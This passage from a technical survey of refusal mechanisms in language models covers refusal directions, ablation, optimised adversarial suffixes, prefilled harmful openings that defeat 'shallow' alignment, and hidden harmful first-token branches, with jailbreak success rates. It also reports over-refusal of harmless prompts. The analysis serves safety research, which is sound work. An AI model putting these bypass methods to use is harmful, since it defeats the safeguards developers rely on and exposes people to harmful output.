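Evidence on larger models is mixed, and size alone does not determine whether changing one direction is enough to suppress refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing one direction ended most refusals in small Qwen 3 models but few in those with 8 billion or more parameters. Removing secondary directions also affected refusal, but adding them barely caused it, and Winninger does not know whether this reflects the model or a mistake in the method.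 Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, report that editing a single direction in an open model with 320 billion parameters lowered refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests, although some refusals remained in a few categories.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides safety. Joad and colleagues estimated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions that lack necessary information, and of requests that treat the model as a human. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

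Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, refusal rose from 50 percent to between 92 and 100 percent on harmful prompts, and to between 93 and 100 percent on harmless ones. The main exception in the other models was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal to about two-thirds in Llama and did not raise it in Qwen. Any two directions will look alike at a strength where the model refuses almost everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. The directions followed a similar trade-off at those strengths too.

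The directions differed more in the wording they produced. Adding the direction for humanising requests produced replies about the model not being a person, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. The classifier counted all of these as refusals.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. In a test pool that mixed the kinds of refusal, removing the direction for a single kind ended at most 14 percent of refusals in Gemma, 14 to 39 percent in Llama and 1 to 74 percent in Qwen. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds ended 70 to 87 percent. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with their mixed-pool results, where removing it ended 2 to 14 percent of refusals.

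A simple model shows how directions can act alike when added but not when removed. Suppose each of the eleven directions has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and a specific part,

$$r_i = c + s_i, \qquad \|c\|^2 = \|s_i\|^2 = 0.5,$$

and that the specific parts are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then $c \cdot c = 0.5$, in the middle of the measured range. Adding any $r_i$ adds the same amount of $c$. If $c$ determines whether the model refuses and $s_i$ affects only the wording, every direction will cause refusal equally well.

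If a prompt's activation is $r_j$ and we remove a different direction, $r_i$, the activation becomes $r_j - 0.5\,r_i$, because the dot product of the two is 0.5. The result still contains half of the shared part, $c$, which may be enough for a refusal. Removing the average of all eleven directions instead leaves $s_j - \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average specific part, and this contains none of $c$. Removing a mixed direction can therefore stop refusals that remain when any one of the eleven is removed alone.

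Joad and colleagues studied refusal with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that was active across all eleven kinds of refusal, and a longer list that was active in only one or a few. Adding a direction built from ten refusal features to the model's activations also increased refusal, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

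The shared part partly reconciles the finding of one refusal direction with the finding of many, because different directions that contain it can control refusal in the same way. It does not explain the directions Wollschläger and colleagues found that are perpendicular to the difference of averages, because those directions share no component with that difference at that layer. They also all concern the refusal of harmful requests, so a model may have several routes to that kind of refusal as well as different ways of declining other requests.

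How training creates the shared part is uncertain. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) conjectures that similar training steps on many refusals add up to a common direction. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late in pretraining already have a modest effect on the finished model.

### From an activation to a prompt

The projection on a refusal direction gives a distance to the boundary, but a distance among activations. Suppose a model refuses a prompt $x$ when the projection

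$$z(x) = \hat r \cdot h(x)$$

is above a threshold $b$. The boundary is then flat, as *Escaping Alignment* also assumes in its barrier model, and the distance from the activation to it is

$$M(x) = z(x) - b.$$

This is the activation margin. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) derives the same formula from the other side of the boundary for a detector of malicious instructions hidden in documents.

To turn $M$ into a distance between prompts, one needs to know how fast the projection changes with the input. Let $x$ now stand for the prompt's input embeddings, and let $g$ be the gradient of $z$, which points in the direction where $z$ rises fastest and whose length is the rate of that rise. For a small change $\delta$,

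$$z(x + \delta) \approx z(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

Reaching the boundary requires $g \cdot \delta = -M(x)$. Since $|g \cdot \delta|$ is never more than $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$, the change must have a length of at least $M(x)/\|g\|$, and a change directly against $g$ achieves this. The margin of the prompt is therefore

$$m(x) \approx \frac{M(x)}{\|g(x)\|}.$$

The harmful prompt in the two-dimensional example had a projection of 5.2 and a threshold of 2.5, so its activation margin was 2.7. The nearest boundary in embedding space is about 10 units away if the gradient has length 0.27, and 0.1 units away if it has length 27. In both cases, refusal depends on the same single direction, and removing that direction ends it. Refusal can therefore depend on a single direction without having a thin basin in prompt space.

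A related result for text edits is that ending the refusal takes at least $M/L$ edits if no single edit lowers the projection by more than $L$. With $M = 2.7$ and $L = 0.9$, the minimum is three. If the edits are random, far more might be needed. For example, if each edit moves the projection up or down by 0.3 with equal chance, the typical drift after $k$ edits is $0.3\sqrt{k}$, which reaches 2.7 after 81 edits.

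Having several refusal directions can protect a model against the removal of one without making it much harder to get past by rewording the prompt. Suppose a model refuses if any of three projections is above its threshold, and that bringing down each one alone would take a change of length 1 to the prompt. If someone removes one direction, the other two can still trigger refusal. But if the same change to the prompt brings down all three projections, a change of length 1 ends the refusal. If the three gradients are perpendicular, the shortest change that ends it has length $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. It can be much longer if lowering one projection raises another.

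### How good the local estimate is

The formula assumes that the model is linear near the prompt, and the available tests suggest that this works poorly for changes as large as a real rewording. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested such an estimate on multiple-choice questions instead of refusals. For each reworded question, the researchers used the gradient at a middle layer of a Qwen model to predict how much the correct answer's lead over the other options would shrink. A predicted drop larger than the lead should mean that the model changes its answer. Almost none of the predicted drops were that large, even though some rewordings did change the answer.

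The estimate still helped somewhat in identifying which questions were at risk. Given one rewording that caused an error and one that didn't, it ranked the first as riskier 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The original lead alone did so 87 percent of the time. Combining the lead with the size of the change at the middle layer and how much it grew by the final layer raised this to 91 percent. The later layers' effect on a change matters a great deal, and a gradient from one layer of the original prompt misses much of it.

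*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a compatible result for models that generate text by gradually removing noise. Dividing the margin by the sensitivity was useful as a local diagnostic but was not a generally better measure of robustness.

Calculating the refusal boundary exactly is not a realistic alternative. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a language model's decision boundary as the prompts for which its two most probable answers are equally probable, and notes that finding it could be computationally impossible in practice. A refusal boundary is even harder to find, because thousands of differently worded answers count as refusals.

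Measuring at only one layer can also mislead. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, but the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language, had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English direction at layer 30. The Bashkir signal was strongest between layers 35 and 40, so someone who measured only the English direction at layer 30 might wrongly conclude that translation into Bashkir had erased the activation margin.

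### Editing activations and writing prompts

Someone who has a model's weights can remove a direction from every activation, whatever the prompt. This does not involve the gradient $g$, and its success depends on whether other directions can still produce a refusal. A user who can only write prompts has to find a prompt whose activations fall on the non-refusal side of the boundary, and most points in activation space may not correspond to any prompt.

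Prompts can produce at least some of the relevant activations. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix that worked on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix lowered the similarity between harmful requests' activations and the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for and found suffixes that also suppressed one of their independent directions. With these suffixes, the model answered 36 percent of the harmful requests, about as many as when they removed that direction inside the model.

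These searches used the model's gradients, so they show that suitable prompts exist, but not that an ordinary user would find them. Prompts can also succeed by means other than moving the activations along the refusal direction. With its default system prompt, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent of the HarmBench requests after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. The unaltered model gave them to 36 percent when an automated search optimised a suffix for each request, and to none with general-purpose adversarial prompts written by people. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2 percent with the direction removed, 79.5 percent with optimised suffixes and 28.4 percent with the human-written prompts. Optimised suffixes therefore succeeded about as often as removing the direction on Qwen, but eight times as often on Llama.

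## How far into the answer safety training reaches

An experimenter can write the first few words of a model's answer and let the model continue. How it continues depends on the model's response depth, which is how many tokens into an answer safety training still changes what the model is likely to write.

### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment. The work was one of three outstanding papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories.

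The chat models' refusals nearly all opened the same way. Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". The researchers then made the base models start with such phrases and measured how often the full answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
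| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models were about as safe as the two chat models were with no opening supplied, when they gave harmful answers to 0 and 2.1 percent of the instructions. In ordinary text, someone who apologizes and refuses a request rarely goes on to fulfill it, and base models learn this pattern without safety training. Developers could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

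That shows a shortcut exists. To find out whether training had taken it, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$ and the part of an answer written before token $t$, it is

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the only choice is between a refusal and an answer, and training raises the chance of refusal from 5 to 95 percent, the divergence is 2.65. If training raises it from 1 to 2 percent, the divergence is 0.004.

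The researchers measured this divergence on harmful answers to the 330 instructions, which they took from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once some harmful text was in place, the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

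Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. The divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of the divergence may have little to do with safety.

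A small divergence per token can add up. Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of breaking off a harmful answer at each token, and training raises this to 2 percent. The divergence at each token is only 0.004, but training raises the chance of breaking off within 50 tokens from 39 to 64 percent. A low divergence curve therefore doesn't prove that training has no effect late in an answer, and a behavioural test is needed as well.

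Bach and colleagues also tried amplifying the remaining difference. At each step, they lowered the score of every token that the base model preferred, in proportion to the gap between the two models. When an answer began with four tokens of harmful text, this cut the rate of harmful continuations from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. The remaining difference therefore favoured safe answers but was too weak, at least that close to the start.

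### Why the effect fades

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary safety training doesn't account for how far into an answer the model can still refuse. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

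Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, puts the second half of this into mathematics. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The "harm information" at position $t$ is the average squared change in this expectation,

$$I_t = E\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big],$$

and these terms add up to the total variance of harm. Young proves that the training signal at a position can be large only if $I_t$ is. If the first few tokens settle whether the answer will be harmful, every later position gets no signal at all.

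Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 10 percent of the time and always finishes it. All of the harm information is then at the first token. If the model instead abandons the answer at token 50 in a fifth of those cases, the total variance is 0.0736, with 0.0576 at the first token and 0.016 at token 50, so token 50 has 22 percent of the harm information. But if training makes harmful openings a hundred times rarer, the information at token 50 also shrinks a hundredfold, even if the model still abandons a fifth of those answers.

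Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. The theorem supports this only if the opening of an answer fully determines whether the answer is harmful, which isn't true of a model that sometimes starts to comply and then refuses. The predicted link between harm information and divergence also assumes that each token position has its own weights, whereas a real model uses the same weights at every position. Depth does vary in practice, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training schedule nearly tripled the suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100.

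A second 2026 explanation, from Lyu, Cai and colleagues in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, is based on a model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. When a developer trains a model on a complete refusal, the base model gives the first words a low probability, but it gives the rest a high probability once those first words are in place. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, so the push is 90 times larger for a token with a probability of 0.1 than for one with a probability of 0.99.

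The theorem covers training on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It assumes that after some position the base model gives every correct token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. Each training step then changes the predictions after that position by an amount at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. If the steps are small enough, these predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training.

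To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ is 1, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half of the maximum push. Lyu and colleagues describe their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, which seems right. The average may combine many near-certain tokens with a few positions where several words are plausible, since a model can give refusal a high probability while spreading that probability over different wordings.

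Training in the opposite direction gives better evidence for the mechanism. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful answers, the error and the training signal were largest at the first few tokens, where the model had been likely to refuse. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

Consistency also predicts that the start of an answer isn't special. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short piece of harmful text partway through a refusal. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B both went on to write harmful content more than 75 percent of the time, so the latest text outweighed the opening refusal. This makes "a few tokens deep" a slightly misleading description, since safety training had not secured the later part of a refusal either. The test doesn't show that weak training signals are the cause, though, because a model that had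 never seen such mixed answers in training might do the same.

Bach and colleagues offer a third account, in which the training signal weakens at later tokens because those tokens depend on longer stretches of context. This is less convincing because, in these models, the signal from every token passes through the same number of layers on its way to the weights, so a later position doesn't by itself mean a longer path.

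### What the model still represents

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a model continuing a harmful answer has an internal sign that the text is harmful, but that this sign doesn't affect the next word. The researchers first confirmed that models refuse less often once an answer has a harmful opening, using much longer openings than earlier studies had. On AdvBench requests, 25 tokens of harmful text reduced refusal in open models from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that abandoned the harmful answer later or without saying so.

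They then interrupted the harmful answers by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Chat models see these markers just before every answer in training, including every refusal. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4 percent of AdvBench requests without the markers and 90.8 percent with them. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose back above 95 percent with the markers. The weights had not changed, so the models could still refuse, but ordinary continuation did not trigger a refusal.

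The researchers also trained linear probes to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, using activations recorded every 25 tokens. Probes that read the inserted markers were more than 99.5 percent accurate across several model families, better than probes that read the last token of the answer. On Gemma 2 9B, a marker probe caught at least 99.7 percent of harmful answers in each of four test sets not used in its training, and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. In the wider tests, the probes kept working up to 2,500 tokens into an answer.

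The probes don't show that safety training created this signal. Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to separate at the very start of the answer and became easier to separate as text accumulated, so much of what the probe read may have been a summary of the text so far. Any model that understands text might contain such a summary, and running the same probes on base models would show whether safety training adds to it. The refusals after an inserted marker are stronger evidence, because there the model acted on the signal. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the probe was nearly perfect but the markers restored refusal less reliably, so a signal that a probe can read doesn't always lead the model to refuse. Similarly, models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions when they read a prompt.

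These results limit what one can infer from a short response depth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts the evidence for shallow alignment in selected models but notes that finding refusal in one place doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Response depth is still a practical concern. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to supplied openings.

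### How one token makes a cliff

If the first token largely determines whether a model refuses, a small change in the prompt can greatly change the probability of refusal. In some models, the first token is a very good indicator of whether the answer is a refusal. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B began its answers to harmful requests with "I" with an average probability of 0.95. For harmless requests, the most probable first token was "Here", at 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that "I" opened the large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers.

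A language model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $z$ be the score of the refusal token minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The probability of starting with a refusal is then exactly the logistic function

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

| Score $z$ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% |

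Suppose that each rewording of a prompt lowers the score by 1. The first four rewordings reduce the probability of refusal by 12 percentage points, and the next four reduce it by 76. Although the score falls steadily, someone who sees only the answers will notice almost no change and then a sudden switch from refusal to compliance. A sharp boundary in prompt space is therefore not evidence of a sharp change inside the model.

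The score also contains information that sampled answers don't. Twenty answers could hardly distinguish a prompt that scores 6 from one that scores 4, although the second is a third closer to the boundary. For the same reason, a random walk that recorded $z$ would have a usable autocorrelation even in regions where the model always refuses. But like any height computed from token probabilities, $z$ misses refusals that don't use the expected wording.

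How far refusal falls at the cliff depends on what happens after the first token. If a model that has started to answer turns back with probability $c$, the total probability of refusal is

$$R = \sigma(z) + \big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)\,c.$$

At a score of −2, refusal falls to 12 percent with $c = 0$ but only to 56 percent with $c = 0.5$, where it can never go below 50 percent however low the score. Young's analysis suggests that training could raise $c$ by penalizing the model for failing to turn back at a token. A penalty of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of turning back, so $\beta = 4$ raises a 1 percent chance to 36 percent.

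### Harmful branches beside a safe opening

In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhou and Wang measured how models continue their answers to harmful requests after different first tokens. They used 100 requests and three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For each request, they made the model begin with each of its 100 most probable first tokens and sampled 100 continuations per token, so each model produced 10,000 answers per request and a million in total.

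Each first token starts a branch, and the branch's risk is the share of its continuations that a judge labels harmful:

$$h_x(v) = \Pr[\text{the answer to } x \text{ is harmful} \mid \text{its first token is } v].$$

Zhou and Wang call a branch high-risk if this share is at least 50 percent. They then selected the requests whose most probable first token led to no harmful answers in 100 tries, and counted how many of these had a high-risk branch elsewhere among the 100 tokens.

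| Model | Requests with a safe top token | Of these, with a hidden high-risk branch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 34 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94 | 64 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 87 | 30 | 34.5% |

An ordinary test would have recorded most of these requests as safe. Chance explains little of the result, because a branch counts only if about 50 or more of its 100 answers are harmful, and a branch with a true harmful rate of 30 percent would almost never reach that. Chance matters more in maps that keep only the worst answer in each cell. The "safe" labels are less certain than the harmful ones, since a top token with no harmful answers in 100 tries could still have a true harmful rate of up to 3 percent.

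The shares are a poor way to rank the models. Gemma 4 has the highest share partly because so many of its requests passed the first check, whereas Gemma 3 had already given a harmful answer to 36 requests after the most probable token. If we count requests with either problem, both Gemma models have 70 out of 100 and Qwen has 43.

A hidden branch can also be too improbable to matter in normal use. For plain requests to Gemma 4, 3.5 percent of answers that began with the most probable token were harmful, and the figure was the same when Zhou and Wang weighted each branch by its probability. It rose to 14.2 percent only when all 100 branches counted equally. Their sampling settings keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the total probability. If a model gave "I" a probability of 0.95, as Llama 3 8B did on average for harmful requests, these settings would discard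 every other first token. The hidden branches would then matter mainly to someone who can choose the first token or find a prompt that makes a risky one likely.

Even when the researchers made Gemma 4 begin each answer with an unlikely token, only 14.2 percent of the answers were harmful, so a single token was seldom enough to produce a harmful answer. Some of the 100 tokens could have begun a refusal anyway, so it is hard to say how often the model began a harmful answer and then changed course.

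The same first token can also carry a different risk after different prompts. Zhou and Wang found 67 cases in which an adversarial rewriting made a high-risk token Qwen's most probable first token. In 38 of them, that token had also been among the 100 most probable for the original request, but its risk there was low. The prompt must therefore have influenced the answer beyond the first token, which a model of refusal with one score and one decision leaves out.

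The judge for all of the labels was a Qwen model that was also one of the three models tested. It counted any attempt to comply as harmful, including vague or incorrect ones. A judge that required useful detail would probably find fewer high-risk branches.

### Models that reason first

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first token of the answer comes after hundreds of others. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies four such open models and suggests that their refusals are less cleanly localised than those of earlier chat models. The decision whether to refuse can form during the reasoning, so counting tokens from the start of the answer can miss it.

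The decision to refuse can also be reversed at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track how strongly a model's activations indicated refusal while it reasoned about a harmful request. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. In better-aligned models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, it dropped little or rose. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

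Training can change where in an answer a model diverges from its base model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence that stays high throughout answers to safety-related prompts and very low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before stating its decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over that assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. The effect of safety training is still concentrated around one decision, but that decision comes later in the answer. Neither result shows whether the model would stop partway through a harmful answer, because a model that has learned a new way of discussing dangerous requests will differ from its base model at every token whether or not it would stop.

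### A broad basin with a short response depth

The formula for $R$ shows why a model can have a wide refusal basin but little response depth. The basin's width depends on how many wordings keep the score $z$ high, while response depth depends on $c$, the chance that the model returns to refusing after a harmful start. Training can raise $z$ for every wording of a request and leave $c$ near zero. Llama 2 7B came close to this in Qi and colleagues' tests. It gave no harmful answers to the 330 plain instructions, but when the researchers supplied enough of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully more than half the time.

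The two are not fully independent. With the boundary at $R = 0.5$, a 20 percent chance of turning back moves the edge of the basin from $z = 0$ to about $z = -0.5$, which might be less than the effect of one rewording. At 50 percent or more, the edge disappears, because the model refuses at least half the time whatever the score. A moderate improvement in response depth would barely show on a map of refusal probability, while a large one would change it completely.

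Even a moderate improvement in a model's ability to turn back after it starts to answer makes repeated attempts much less likely to succeed. At a score of 6, in the middle of the basin, a model starts to answer about once in 400 tries. If it never turns back, the chance of at least one full answer in 1,000 tries is 92 percent. If it turns back nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 22 percent, even though the refusal probability on a single try rises only from 99.75 to 99.98 percent.

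## Which kinds of training change the shape

Training the same model in two ways and measuring both versions gives better evidence about which kind of training makes a refusal deep. Comparing finished models can't show this, because they differ in size, data and method all at once. Researchers have varied the wording of refusals, the training objective, the choice and order of examples, and the point in the answer where the model either refuses or complies. Most measured only one or two kinds of depth.

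### Why repeated openings produce one direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets argues that the refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ inside a model, comes from the way refusals begin. The argument covers training on example refusals and considers only the first token of each.

At the last layer, a model scores each token $v$ by taking the dot product of the activation with an output vector $w_v$ that belongs to that token. If the correct first token is $r$, training pushes the activation in the direction

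$$w_r - \sum_v p(v)\, w_v,$$

towards the vector for $r$ and away from the average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently expects. When every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same vector, whatever its subject. When refusals start with different words, the pushes spread out.

Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, which for vectors $m_1, \dots, m_N$ is

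$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \|m_i\|^2}{\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i (m_i \cdot u)^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, and the denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. Vectors that all point the same way have a stable rank of 1.

For the first tokens of refusals, the stable rank has a simple form. Represent each example's correct token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. All $N$ vectors have length 1, so the numerator is $N$. The single direction with the largest share is that of the commonest token, and its total is the number of refusals that start with it. If that token opens a share $f_{\max}$ of the refusals, then

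$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}.$$

One opening gives a stable rank of 1, and four equally common openings give 4. A split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent gives 1.43, and adding rare openings wouldn't raise that if the most common one stayed at 70 percent. Varying the phrasing doesn't raise the stable rank either if the first token stays the same. At least 96.1 percent of Llama 2's own answers to harmful instructions began with "I", and a training set that uniform would have a stable rank of at most 1.04.

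This lemma is about the training targets, but the refusal direction is in the activations of the middle layers. Labunets proves that if the layers in between acted as a single linear map, the same for every prompt, they could change the stable rank by a factor of at most $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. A map fitted to the data had a $\kappa$ of about 15, so the bound would allow a change of more than 200-fold and rules out very little.

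Labunets measured the training signal in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, using 80 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The refusals drew on a pool of 1 to 16 openings, and the signal's stable rank rose with the number of openings. In every setting, the stable rank was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so the signal kept its variety as it passed back through the network.

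Labunets also tested whether training moves activations along the refusal direction, by taking one small training step for each prompt. When the training target was a refusal, activations in the middle of the model moved towards refusal. When the target was a compliant answer or random English words, activations moved the other way. But the model had already learned to refuse before these steps, so the test shows that more refusal training moves activations along the existing direction, but not how that direction first arose.

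### Varied openings in a small model

Labunets tested whether varying the first token of refusals makes refusal harder to remove by training the 1-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Separate versions learned from refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used about equally often. Labunets stopped training each version at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60 percent of the questions, then estimated its refusal direction and removed it. Versions trained on more first tokens tended to have a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers and a smaller drop in refusal after the removal.

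Labunets tracked the effect throughout training for two of the versions. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, that means 22 fewer refusals and 15 fewer, and confirming such a small difference would require repeated training runs. In both versions, removal worked best during a short period of training and less well afterwards, so the gap at a matched refusal rate may not hold in a fully trained model.

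A second test kept the model fixed and varied the prompts. Labunets chose some sets of 80 harmful prompts whose reference refusals began in similar ways and others whose refusals began in more varied ways. Removing one direction weakened refusal less on the more varied sets. This is weaker evidence about training, since the model didn't change. Prompts with varied reference refusals are probably more varied themselves, so any single direction would fit them less well.

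The training changed the depth of refusal inside the model, but only in how well it resists the removal of a single direction. An attacker with the weights could remove several directions, which Labunets did not try. The experiment also didn't include reworded prompts, and it can't measure over-refusal as a side effect because the training taught the model to refuse harmless questions.

### Leaving out the stock phrase

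*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports another experiment with the openings of refusals, this one on over-refusal. Kim and Kim split the refusals in a public safety data set into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals.

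| Refusals used to train Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Rationale first, then statement | 60% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% |

Leaving out the stock statement nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, but compliance on a second set of harmful prompts also rose, from 2 to 6 percent. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed statement leads a model to associate refusal with alarming words instead of harmful intent. Varying the statement among 15 wordings also reduced over-refusal, but by less than leaving it out.

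These results fit the stable-rank account. A rationale that names the requested action begins differently for almost every request, so no single first token can dominate. But Kim and Kim did not measure refusal directions. A specific rationale also gives the model more information about why a request is harmful, and that alone could explain the gain.

The robustness tests used four sets of harmful prompts that included adversarial rewritings. Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 21 percent of these prompts after training on the full refusals and 20 percent after training on rationales alone. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 16 and 15 percent. Each model's average score on six tests of general ability also differed by no more than one point between the two kinds of training. Training on rationales alone therefore shrank the refusal basin around harmless prompts without noticeably shrinking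 it around harmful ones.

### Imitation, reasoning and preferences

Developers can also change the training method while keeping the subject the same. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways. The first method, imitation, has the model copy example answers. The second adds a chain of reasoning before each answer to explain why the request is safe or harmful. The third, a form of preference training called ORPO, raises the odds of a safe answer relative to an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

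The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests in adversarial wordings. The StrongREJECT test used seven forms of request, from plain questions to role play and scrambled text.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
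|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
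| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
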